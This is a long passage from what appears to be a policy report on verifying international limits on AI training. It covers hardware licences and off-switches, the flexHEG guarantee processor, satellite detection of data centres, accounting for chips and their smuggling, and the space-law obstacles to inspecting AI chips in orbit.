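Petrie's blocks would also work as off-switches. Each would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked. An authority could renew it by sending a signed licence, which the block would check against a key fixed in the silicon. When the allowance reached zero, the block would stop its piece of logic and the chip would fail.

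A milder scheme, from a RAND study that Ansari cites, would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal. The study compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already uses licences to switch processor features on and off. At that speed, the site in the worked example would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 29 days.

When inspectors can visit a site, the last resort is cutting the power. Licences might replace this at a closed site, since the parties could refuse to renew them if they suspected a violation. The verifier would then rely entirely on the licensing mechanism, with no one at the site to check whether it had worked.

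An expiring licence by itself also sets the same limit whatever the chip is used for. If it allowed 10²¹ FLOP per chip each month, the owner could still use the full allowance of the 10,000 chips for one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A much smaller allowance would prevent this, but the chips would then sit idle for most of the month even if their owner only wanted to run finished models.

Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This goes well beyond the Chip Security Act, which its supporters say does not contain a kill switch, and is much closer to such a switch.

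### Limits on links between chips

Scher and Thiergart's cap on communication between groups of chips relies on inspectors to check the cables. Other proposals would build the limit into the chips. Each chip could communicate at full speed with a fixed set of others, called a pod, and only slowly with anything else. One version, which began as a question the Bureau of Industry and Security put to industry, limits communication outside the pod to 1 GB per second.

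That limit is 8,000 times looser than the 125 KB per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested. It would still have slowed the training of Llama 3.1 405B considerably if applied to each group of chips, since that run needed about 131 GB per second. But research that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite has since cut the communication needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100, which would reduce Llama's requirement to about 1.3 GB per second, almost within the limit.

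Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the largest. Ansari found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing, and rates limits built into chips as speculative. A chip designed to today's limit would probably still be in use after better training methods had made that limit obsolete.

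### The flexHEG guarantee processor

The flexHEG would combine most of these functions. All instructions and data for the AI chip would pass through the added security processor, called the guarantee processor, which would encrypt and sign the output. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure around the two chips, the device would erase its secret keys and might also blow fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

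Because the guarantee processor would handle all the traffic, it could connect operations to a specific model and avoid counting the same work twice. Its designers expect it to verify how much compute a run used, which data went into it and which training methods the developer used. By accounting for all of a chip's time, it could also support claims that the chip had *not* done something, which a verifier who can't enter the site could not otherwise check. With a flexHEG on every chip, the operator could show, without revealing its code or data, that no run passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

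Its designers are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but concede that early versions may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. Good physical security could take several years to develop. Nobody has yet established how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

Rival states would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough, because chipmakers work in a hurry and buyers are poor judges of security. Published designs such as OpenTitan are better, but a very suspicious state might still fear a weakness that the designer had planted. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this to two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie discuss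 three ways to deal with the problem:

- **Joint design.** The rivals develop the device together and justify each choice to one another, so that a choice with no good technical reason stands out.
- **Duplication.** Each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in costs from 5% to 10% of the price of the chip as an example of what buyers might tolerate. The blocs could also nest their enclosures one inside another.
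- **Exchange.** Each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips, so that both have a reason to make them strong. This would not work for the guarantee processor, since its maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other side's chips.

The parties would then watch the factories. Among other checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in every thousand. If n devices had a planted flaw, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

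1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that the examiners' sample includes at least one flawed device is about 10% if 100 devices are flawed, 63% if 1,000 are and more than 99.99% if 10,000 are. A state that wanted to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month at the site in the worked example would need all 10,000, so this check suits a limit on training well, provided that the examiners recognised the flaw. It suits other purposes less well, since smuggling out a finished model, for example, might take only one flawed device. Because the check takes place before delivery, a verifier could rely on it for a closed site, but it provides no evidence about what the owner does to the chips afterwards.

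### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's survey of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, not the verdict of a panel, and some mechanisms have more than one because a simple version is further along than a secure one:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; recognising training among cooperative users; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing customers access to cloud computing; export controls; licensing based on companies' own reports |
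| Near-term: engineering, but no basic research | Identity checks on customers; location from signal delay; chip registers; attestation with commercial chips; external limits on cluster networks; control of the chip supply chain |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters; attestation of workloads; proof-of-training; flexHEG claims; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
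| Speculative | Training that several parties must jointly approve; link limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Operation counters, proof-of-training, flexHEG claims and off-switches all fit a multilateral treaty well but need research. The mechanisms that work today mostly depend on a government's authority over companies in its own territory.

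There are exceptions. Ansari also considers power monitoring, chip registers and physical inspection well suited to a treaty, and rates each as deployable or nearly so. But inspection, the strongest of the three, requires access to the site, so the mismatch is worse when access is denied.

The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that new chips would need another 4 years to replace enough of the old ones. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore take effect between late 2031 and spring 2034. The governments concerned can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage might erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one, as China builds its own industry and training spreads over more sites. On the pessimistic view, only the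 fastest schedule would finish in time. While the old chips were being replaced, the parties would also have to keep track of them, since they would have no meter or switch.

### Evidence of tampering, and who looks for it

No one has shown that a chip can indefinitely resist a state that owns it. Ansari argues that it doesn't need to, and distinguishes three kinds of opponent. Companies trying to avoid the cost of a licence will mostly look for software flaws, which existing techniques can largely prevent. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack the hardware, but only selectively. States have laboratories that can alter or probe an individual chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible. Ansari therefore worries more about a flaw inserted at the factory and shared by every chip.

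Ansari thinks the appropriate standard is tamper-evident hardware. Breaking the rules should cost companies and smaller groups more than following them, and an attack by a state should leave traces that can be found later. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

The argument about how many chips a state would have to alter is persuasive for a high threshold, but it weakens as the threshold falls. A state could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by altering only 1,000 chips, or 100 if it could wait ten months.

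A bigger difficulty at a closed site is that verifiers cannot look for physical traces of tampering. Ansari expects them to detect tampering by carrying out inspections, cutting open sample chips and checking the register for inconsistencies, but at a closed site they would have only the register. A flexHEG that erased its keys would produce an inconsistency, because it could no longer sign its reports. But at the 9% annual failure rate that Forethought uses, about 900 chips at the site in the worked example would stop reporting each year because of ordinary faults, and the verifiers could not examine them to find any that someone had opened. A closed site would therefore need the tamper-proof hardware that Ansari rejects as unrealistic.

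No known study examines any of these mechanisms for chips in orbit. Ansari's survey does not mention such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions satellite networks only as a possible route for messages between a landmark server and a chip. It describes a method for calculating a chip's distance from servers in known locations, but does not discuss chips that are moving around the Earth.

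### Who holds the switch

Even a perfect off-switch would give whoever controlled it power over another country's economy and perhaps its armed forces. The controller would usually be the United States, because most advanced AI chips come from American designers. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, not technical, and notes that the IAEA has no power to shut down a country's reactors from Vienna. The flexHEG's designers thought that fully automatic checks on the device were probably not feasible, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty.

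China's reaction to much weaker measures suggests how it would respond. After the Chip Security Act appeared in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company publicly denied that they contained kill switches or backdoors. In July 2026, when the three chip bills were about to be added to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

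Nvidia and the bill's supporters are right that measuring a chip's location does not disable it. China's suspicion is still reasonable, because American proposals openly treat tracking as a first step. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early and influential study of the method, suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock down chips that misbehaved or turned up in restricted places. Foster's planned licences would be another step beyond tracking.

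The usual answer is to share control among several parties. Under one proposal, an operating licence would be valid only if all, or a majority, of a group of governments signed it. Under another, a large training run could not begin until every required party had approved it. Nobody has built a prototype of joint approval. Its designers would have to decide who holds the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

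The sovereignty problem would remain whichever voting rule was chosen. Under a unanimity rule, any government could halt the others' chips by refusing to sign, while under a majority rule a coalition could halt a single state's. If only the United States and China voted, a majority would require both, so under either rule each could switch off the other's data centres. That would be more symmetrical than the present arrangement, in which only one of them controls the supply of chips. But a government that refuses to let inspectors into a military data centre is unlikely to let a rival decide each month whether the machines inside may run.

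## Finding undeclared data centres: satellite images and chip counts

Attestation, meters and location checks cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, because unregistered chips send no reports. A verifier could look for the building in satellite images, or compare the number of chips made with the number it can locate. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a "less robust" supplement to their six layers. Much of the public evidence on both methods comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the AI industry.

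### What images of the ground show

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory with extra equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of large data centres lists three features that together set one apart:

- cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the building
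- a substation, which connects the site to the grid (in China, often inside a building of its own)

Satellite images also show how far construction has progressed. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are coarse but show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows what outsiders can learn about a data centre in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Two more were running by August 2026. The main evidence that the buildings were running was the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. For one building, Epoch AI also relied on cars parked outside. It estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power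 (power for the computers themselves) and the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips.

Heat is another sign that a data centre is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images to check, but these come from drones, which a host state can keep out of its airspace.

None of these signs shows what the chips are doing. Even for American commercial sites, the researchers sometimes do not know which company is using the chips. At the rate in the worked example, 81,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days.

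### From fans to chips

To estimate a site's computing power, Epoch AI works from the cooling equipment:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The model estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. One building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow stated in a permit for the same building corresponds to about 212 MW.

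Few estimates will be that close. Based on the product specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, their model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, but they had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They think 80% of their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

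Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error that produced a plausible number would have been harder to notice.

For some sites, the researchers can compare several sources. They have six estimates of the power capacity of each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, based on evidence such as cooling equipment, chip numbers and direct reports. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. A closed military site would probably have fewer sources to compare, because its host would have no reason to publish permits or company reports.

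The step from power to computing adds more uncertainty, because chips differ in how much they can do per watt. The figures below come from the catalogue, except for the H100, whose power use appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns the world's chips:

| Chips | IT power for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, at Horinger | 21 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 14.5 MW |
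| Nvidia Blackwell, at Stargate Abilene | 8.1 MW |

A verifier who measured exactly 10 MW of IT power but did not know the type of chip could therefore only estimate that the site held between about 4,800 and 12,400 H100-equivalents. The 10 MW is also the site's capacity, and Epoch AI says data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### What the catalogue covers

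Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI's catalogue covered sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% figure is out of date. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It lists 99 sites, up from 86 in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gave the coverage as 44%. The 20.2 million total appears to describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since then.

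The researchers concentrate on large sites that began operating in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and they usually hear about a site before they look for it, so coverage of 46% does not mean that satellites find 46% of data centres. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county. They noticed freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

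A state that broke an agreement would not announce its data centre, so a verifier might not even know which county to search. The catalogue is good evidence that analysts can recognise and measure a large data centre once they know roughly where it is, but much weaker evidence that they could find one by searching a whole country. They have found some sites by accident, which is somewhat encouraging. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in the New Albany Business Park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

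Some large data centres also lack obvious outdoor cooling equipment, the most useful feature for recognising them in satellite images. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, although one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon was not trying to hide these sites, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space.

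A treaty would also need a method that both sides could repeat, because a government accused of running an undeclared site would want to see exactly how the accuser reached that conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the catalogue's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

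### How small a site can satellites find?

The claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW depends heavily on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that uses satellite images to predict whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

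Four misses prove little about small data centres, because a program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. The perfect score above 10 MW is stronger evidence the more sites it covers. A program that missed one large site in ten would get a perfect score about 35% of the time on ten sites, but about 4% of the time on 30.

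A national search needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a good detection rate. If the program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW figure with a separate argument about cooling equipment. They compare what a data centre of each size would need with what a US government survey found on ordinary commercial buildings:

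| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Detection by satellite, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | As for 10,000 | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3% of buildings up to about 18,500 m² | Mostly reliable |
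| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | On 43% of all buildings | Infeasible |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in about 2,000 m². A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd, because towers mostly serve much larger buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container and have no distinctive appearance.

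The argument is convincing at both ends of the table but less so in the middle. Only 3% of buildings have central chillers, and the same share of small and medium-sized buildings have cooling towers, so chillers are uncommon too. Better image analysis might find some sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, especially if it included generators and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that they have not established the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than open research suggests.

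More efficient chips, however, make undeclared data centres harder to find. At Stargate Abilene's efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, need only about 8 MW of IT power. Such a site could already be slightly below the size at which Clymer's program succeeded, and later chips will probably need even less power.

Electricity records could help narrow the search, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But many refrigerated buildings and factories also draw power steadily, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States. Lower thresholds would also produce far more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. Utilities would have to hand over the records, and a host that refused inspectors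 might also refuse to allow this.

These judgements all assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think that no one could completely rule out a hidden data centre of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. They say that concealment has been little studied and that they are very uncertain about it. Satellite images that show no undeclared data centre are therefore reassuring about very large sites, but much less so about one the size of the worked example.

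### Counting chips from the factory

Accounting for chips avoids the problem of size, since a chip counts the same in a large building or a small one. The principle is the one that the IAEA uses for nuclear material:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at known sites − chips scrapped

Accounting for AI chips is feasible because so few companies can make advanced ones or their memory. For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties track each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory they could not monitor. The scheme is weakest during transport, and losing a few chips there matters more as the compute threshold falls.

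Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible because it would need to be so large and complex. If lower thresholds brought simpler chips into scope, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

The verifier could also check chipmakers' declarations against the supply of components. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a share of a silicon wafer and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. Epoch AI calculates how much of each component its estimates of chip sales would require, and compares the result with analysts' estimates of supply. Under an agreement, the verifier could use the companies' own records instead of estimates. If a chipmaker declared 100,000 chips but had received memory for 120,000, it would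 have to explain the difference.

Memory is also the main constraint on China's own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. This suggests that China would stay well behind the United States in total computing power, but not that it would stay below a compute threshold. The Horinger site, which runs on Huawei chips, already has eight times the computing power of the worked example.

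### Chips made, minus chips traced

Chips sold before any agreement began are harder to account for. No public register of them exists, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers five large designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and draws on their revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI then divides the total among owners, using what companies have disclosed about their customers and spending.

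Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures to estimate how much could be hidden. They call the units chips, but the totals match the database's figures in H100-equivalents:

- made: 20.2 million
- traced to a named company: 15.7 million
- remainder: 4.5 million

About 1.1 million of the remainder belongs to customers in China, who are not listed individually in the data. The other 3.4 million belongs to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this, leaving around a million. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

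A limit of one million is more reassuring if the compute threshold is high. At the rate in the worked example, a million H100-equivalents would take 29 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans. They would need about 1 GW of power, and a site that large would be hard to hide from satellites. But the same million would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours, and 10,000 of them could do it in 29 days. The verifier would have to locate all but 0.05% of the 20.2 million to rule out a hidden group of that size by accounting alone.

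Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Most of the confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two, although errors in individual estimates should partly cancel out in the total. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain untraced.

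Timing causes further gaps. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia held $21 billion of unsold or undelivered stock at the end of 2025, which the ownership figures leave out. Chips that a manufacturer has sold may also spend weeks or months with a server assembler or waiting for installation. So at any moment, many chips will be outside data centres for legitimate reasons.

A treaty could remove much of this error by giving the verifier the manufacturers' shipping records and each chip's serial number. The parties would declare the chips they held, and the verifier would look for chips that appeared in the shipping records but in no declaration. This comparison is the main use of a chip register in the search for undeclared sites.

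### A known owner is not a known address

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database tracks which companies own chips, but not where the chips are or who uses them. The subtraction above therefore counts a chip as traced if a known company, such as Microsoft, bought it. About 78% of the stock had a named owner, while the catalogue of data centres covers 46%. The two figures are from different dates, but they suggest that roughly a third of the world's AI computing has a known owner but is not in the catalogue.

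Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page says that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. An American verifier might assume that none of those companies' chips are in secret government data centres, but a Chinese verifier would have no reason to assume that and would want to know where the chips were. The remainder of 4.5 million is therefore a better guide to what China might have hidden than to what the United States might have.

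Customs records help locate chips, at least by country. A database that Epoch AI released in October 2026 combines these records with domestic production figures. It indicates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

### What smuggling does to the account

Smuggled chips are the best evidence that large numbers can go missing in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

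- **Diversion.** The researchers added up alleged cases from indictments and journalism, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up on the assumption that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of smuggling. The result was 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a middleman. This gave 700,000.

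Both methods depend on guesses about unobserved activity. The assumed detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and a typical seller might handle 204 chips a year or 12,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, close to the 169,000 in Epoch AI's model. This agreement offers limited support because the resale half of Epoch AI's model uses much of the CNAS method.

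In one of the alleged cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving a gap of about 50,000. That is enough for five data centres like the one in the worked example, but the gap does not show where the chips went or whether anyone broke the law.

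National trade statistics can expose a gap in the same way. For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The 20.2 million total already includes smuggled chips, because the manufacturer recorded each of them as a sale. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies, which puts them within the untraced 4.5 million. They make it less likely that further work would reduce that figure to one million, since smuggled chips alone would make up two-thirds of the million at the median estimate and exceed it at the top of the range. Epoch AI also assumes that none of the chips attributed to the largest buyers ended up in China. If some did, the 4.5 million figure is too low.

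Smuggling also makes any count of China's chips based on official sales less reliable. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips to the 1.1 million already attributed to Chinese customers would raise the country's total by about 60%. Chinese buyers would have to declare those chips when an agreement began, and some might hesitate to admit how they got them. An amnesty for past purchases might therefore improve the initial count more than better satellite images would.

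### Both methods at a closed site

The verifier already knows where a closed site is, so it needs images only to estimate the site's size. If the site in the worked example had 10,000 H100s, it would have about 14.5 MW of IT power. With an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, analysts would estimate 10 to 20 MW. If shipping records showed that the host had received only H100s, that would mean roughly 7,000 to 14,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 21 to 41 days.

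Chip accounting limits how many chips a state could have at closed and undeclared sites. Suppose records show that a state has received a million chips, and inspectors have counted 950,000 at its open sites. No more than 50,000 can then be at closed and undeclared sites combined. If the images suggest that the closed site has 7,000 to 14,000, between 36,000 and 43,000 are still unaccounted for. Every closed site adds similar uncertainty, so a state that exempts several data centres from inspection also makes it harder to tell whether it has an undeclared one.

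Inspecting the open sites would therefore help the verifier learn more about the closed one. Together, satellite images and chip counts could show whether the state had enough chips outside inspected sites to train a forbidden model within a given time.

The limit from accounting holds wherever the missing chips are, because the calculation uses only the number made and the number found. A chip that leaves the factory but never reaches a known site counts as missing, whether it is in a warehouse, in another country or on a satellite.

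## Verifying what is in orbit: space law, tracking and inspection before launch

A rocket launch is hard to hide, so a verifier would probably find AI chips in orbit more easily than chips in an undeclared building. In the worked example, about 139 satellites with 72 chips each would carry the 10,000 H100-equivalents, and ground radars could track all of them. The verifier would find it much harder to establish what was inside the satellites and what their chips were computing. Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons since the early space age, and their experience is the best available guide to verifying a data centre in orbit.

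### Who answers for a satellite

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major space powers. No state can claim territory in orbit, so a country gains no authority over a satellite because it passes overhead. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

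These rules would help an AI agreement because they identify a government that is responsible for each satellite. The Netherlands Space Office's *SSA for Verification*, a 2025 feasibility study for the Dutch foreign ministry, suggests that Article VIII could itself count as verification, since the state of registry oversees what its satellites do. This would do little to reassure a rival, because the state overseeing the satellites would also be the one under suspicion.

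Lawyers who advise companies see more confusion. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) raises the question of whose privacy law would apply if an American satellite processed Europeans' data while circling the Earth every 90 to 120 minutes. Privacy law depends heavily on where people and data are, but a limit on training could avoid much of this difficulty by applying to the satellite itself, wherever it was. The limit would not settle which state was responsible for a foreign customer's training run, a problem that also arises with rented chips on the ground.

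States must also report what they launch. The Registration Convention opened for signature in January 1975 and came into force in September 1976, according to UNOOSA's *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a page from the UN office that keeps the international register. Several states may count as launching states for one satellite, for example if one pays for the launch and another provides the launch site. The *Launch Registration Convention Text* requires them to decide jointly which of them will register it. That state must then give the UN:

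- the names of the launching states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the basic orbit
- the satellite's general function

The convention sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable", so the notice normally comes after the launch. States have registered over 85% of the satellites and other spacecraft sent into orbit or beyond, according to *Constant Vigilance?*, a UNIDIR report by Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill (2023). But the convention would let a state describe the function of one of the 139 satellites as data processing, without stating how many chips the satellite carried or how much power they used.

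In UNIDIR's *Eyes on the Sky* (2019), Daniel Porras proposed that states also register each object's shape, mass, materials, radio frequencies and expected lifetime, so that observers could compare their measurements with the declared profile. States have been reluctant to disclose such details because doing so could expose a military satellite's capabilities. In the legal study *Space Arms Control* (2015), Su cites weak registration as one reason outsiders would struggle to verify a ban on placing weapons in orbit.

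### No right to visit a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite orbiting the Earth. Article XII opens stations, installations, equipment and vehicles to other parties' representatives on a basis of reciprocity, but only if they are on the Moon or another celestial body.

A verifier could send an inspection satellite close to another country's satellite without permission, but the law on this is vague. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests, and to consult before doing something that might cause harmful interference. Su explains that each state largely judges for itself whether its plans would interfere with others, and that consultation need not produce an agreement. Touching the satellite would be harder to defend. Su warns that even removing a dead satellite without consent could intrude on the jurisdiction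 of the state that registered it.

### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967) is the closest precedent for limiting what a satellite may carry. Its parties agree "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, but conventional weapons are not banned. Like a limit on AI training, the ban concerns something inside a satellite that nobody can see from the ground, and it has no verification system.

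The superpowers could accept this in 1967 partly because they had little to gain from cheating. Both had already said they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in orbit. Su recounts that American nuclear tests in space in 1962 disabled at least six satellites, some of them American. Su finds that governments have gone without formal verification when they could detect violations themselves or when violations would bring little advantage. Training in orbit probably meets neither condition, since outsiders could not see it and a successful run might be very valuable.

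Since 2024, the United States has publicly doubted whether Russia will keep to the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In February of that year, US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which President Putin denied. In April, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

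American suspicions centred partly on Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up. Russia said it was testing electronics in high radiation. A US official replied that radiation at that height was above normal for low orbits but not high enough for such tests. Both governments could measure the orbit, but without access to the satellite, neither could publicly settle the dispute over its purpose.

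### Looking inside from outside

In May 2026, officials and outside experts met in Geneva to discuss how governments could verify the ban on placing nuclear weapons in outer space. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, was one of three organisers. According to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), one participant called the Outer Space Treaty "an arms control treaty without a verification regime".

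The participants considered several ways to examine a satellite's contents. A nuclear weapon gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector could pick up from nearby. Several experts thought that a single inspection satellite with a gamma-ray detector could detect a weapon without the owner's help, and would need less time the closer it got. X-ray images would require two inspection satellites lined up on either side of the target, so this method would work best if the owner cooperated. Approaching a satellite without permission could escalate a crisis.

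These methods would help much less with AI chips. A nuclear weapon is forbidden in orbit whatever it is doing, and it is always radioactive. AI chips would be legal under most of the proposed limits, and no known emission reveals from a distance that they are training a model. Even a perfect X-ray image of the hardware would not show what it was computing.

Few participants thought that governments would negotiate a formal verification protocol at present. The most popular proposal was to combine tracking data from governments and companies, coordinated by the UN or a new international body. Some participants worried that adversaries would dismiss an American-led effort as rigged. Sharing the technology, or at least the data, with neutral parties would let those parties reach their own conclusions. Many participants thought verification would be most useful as a deterrent, since a state that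 expected discovery might not put a weapon in orbit. That argument would apply to AI training only if a state had reason to expect discovery.

### What tracking can measure

Space situational awareness (SSA) means detecting, tracking and characterising objects in orbit. Radar is the main tool for low orbits, because it works at night and through cloud. It becomes expensive at greater distances, since the power needed to track an object rises with the fourth power of its distance:

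- from 500 to 1,002 km, the range of heights authorised for SpaceX's Starmind satellites: (1,002 ÷ 500)⁴ ≈ 16 times the power
- from 500 to 35,786 km, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation: (35,786 ÷ 500)⁴ ≈ 26 million times

Trackers therefore rely mostly on telescopes for the highest orbits, although telescopes on the ground need darkness and clear skies. Radio receivers can trace a satellite's signals to their source. Lasers can measure positions about ten times more precisely than radar, but a laser powerful enough to track an uncooperative satellite might also damage its cameras. Infrared sensors in space can detect a satellite's heat even when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow.

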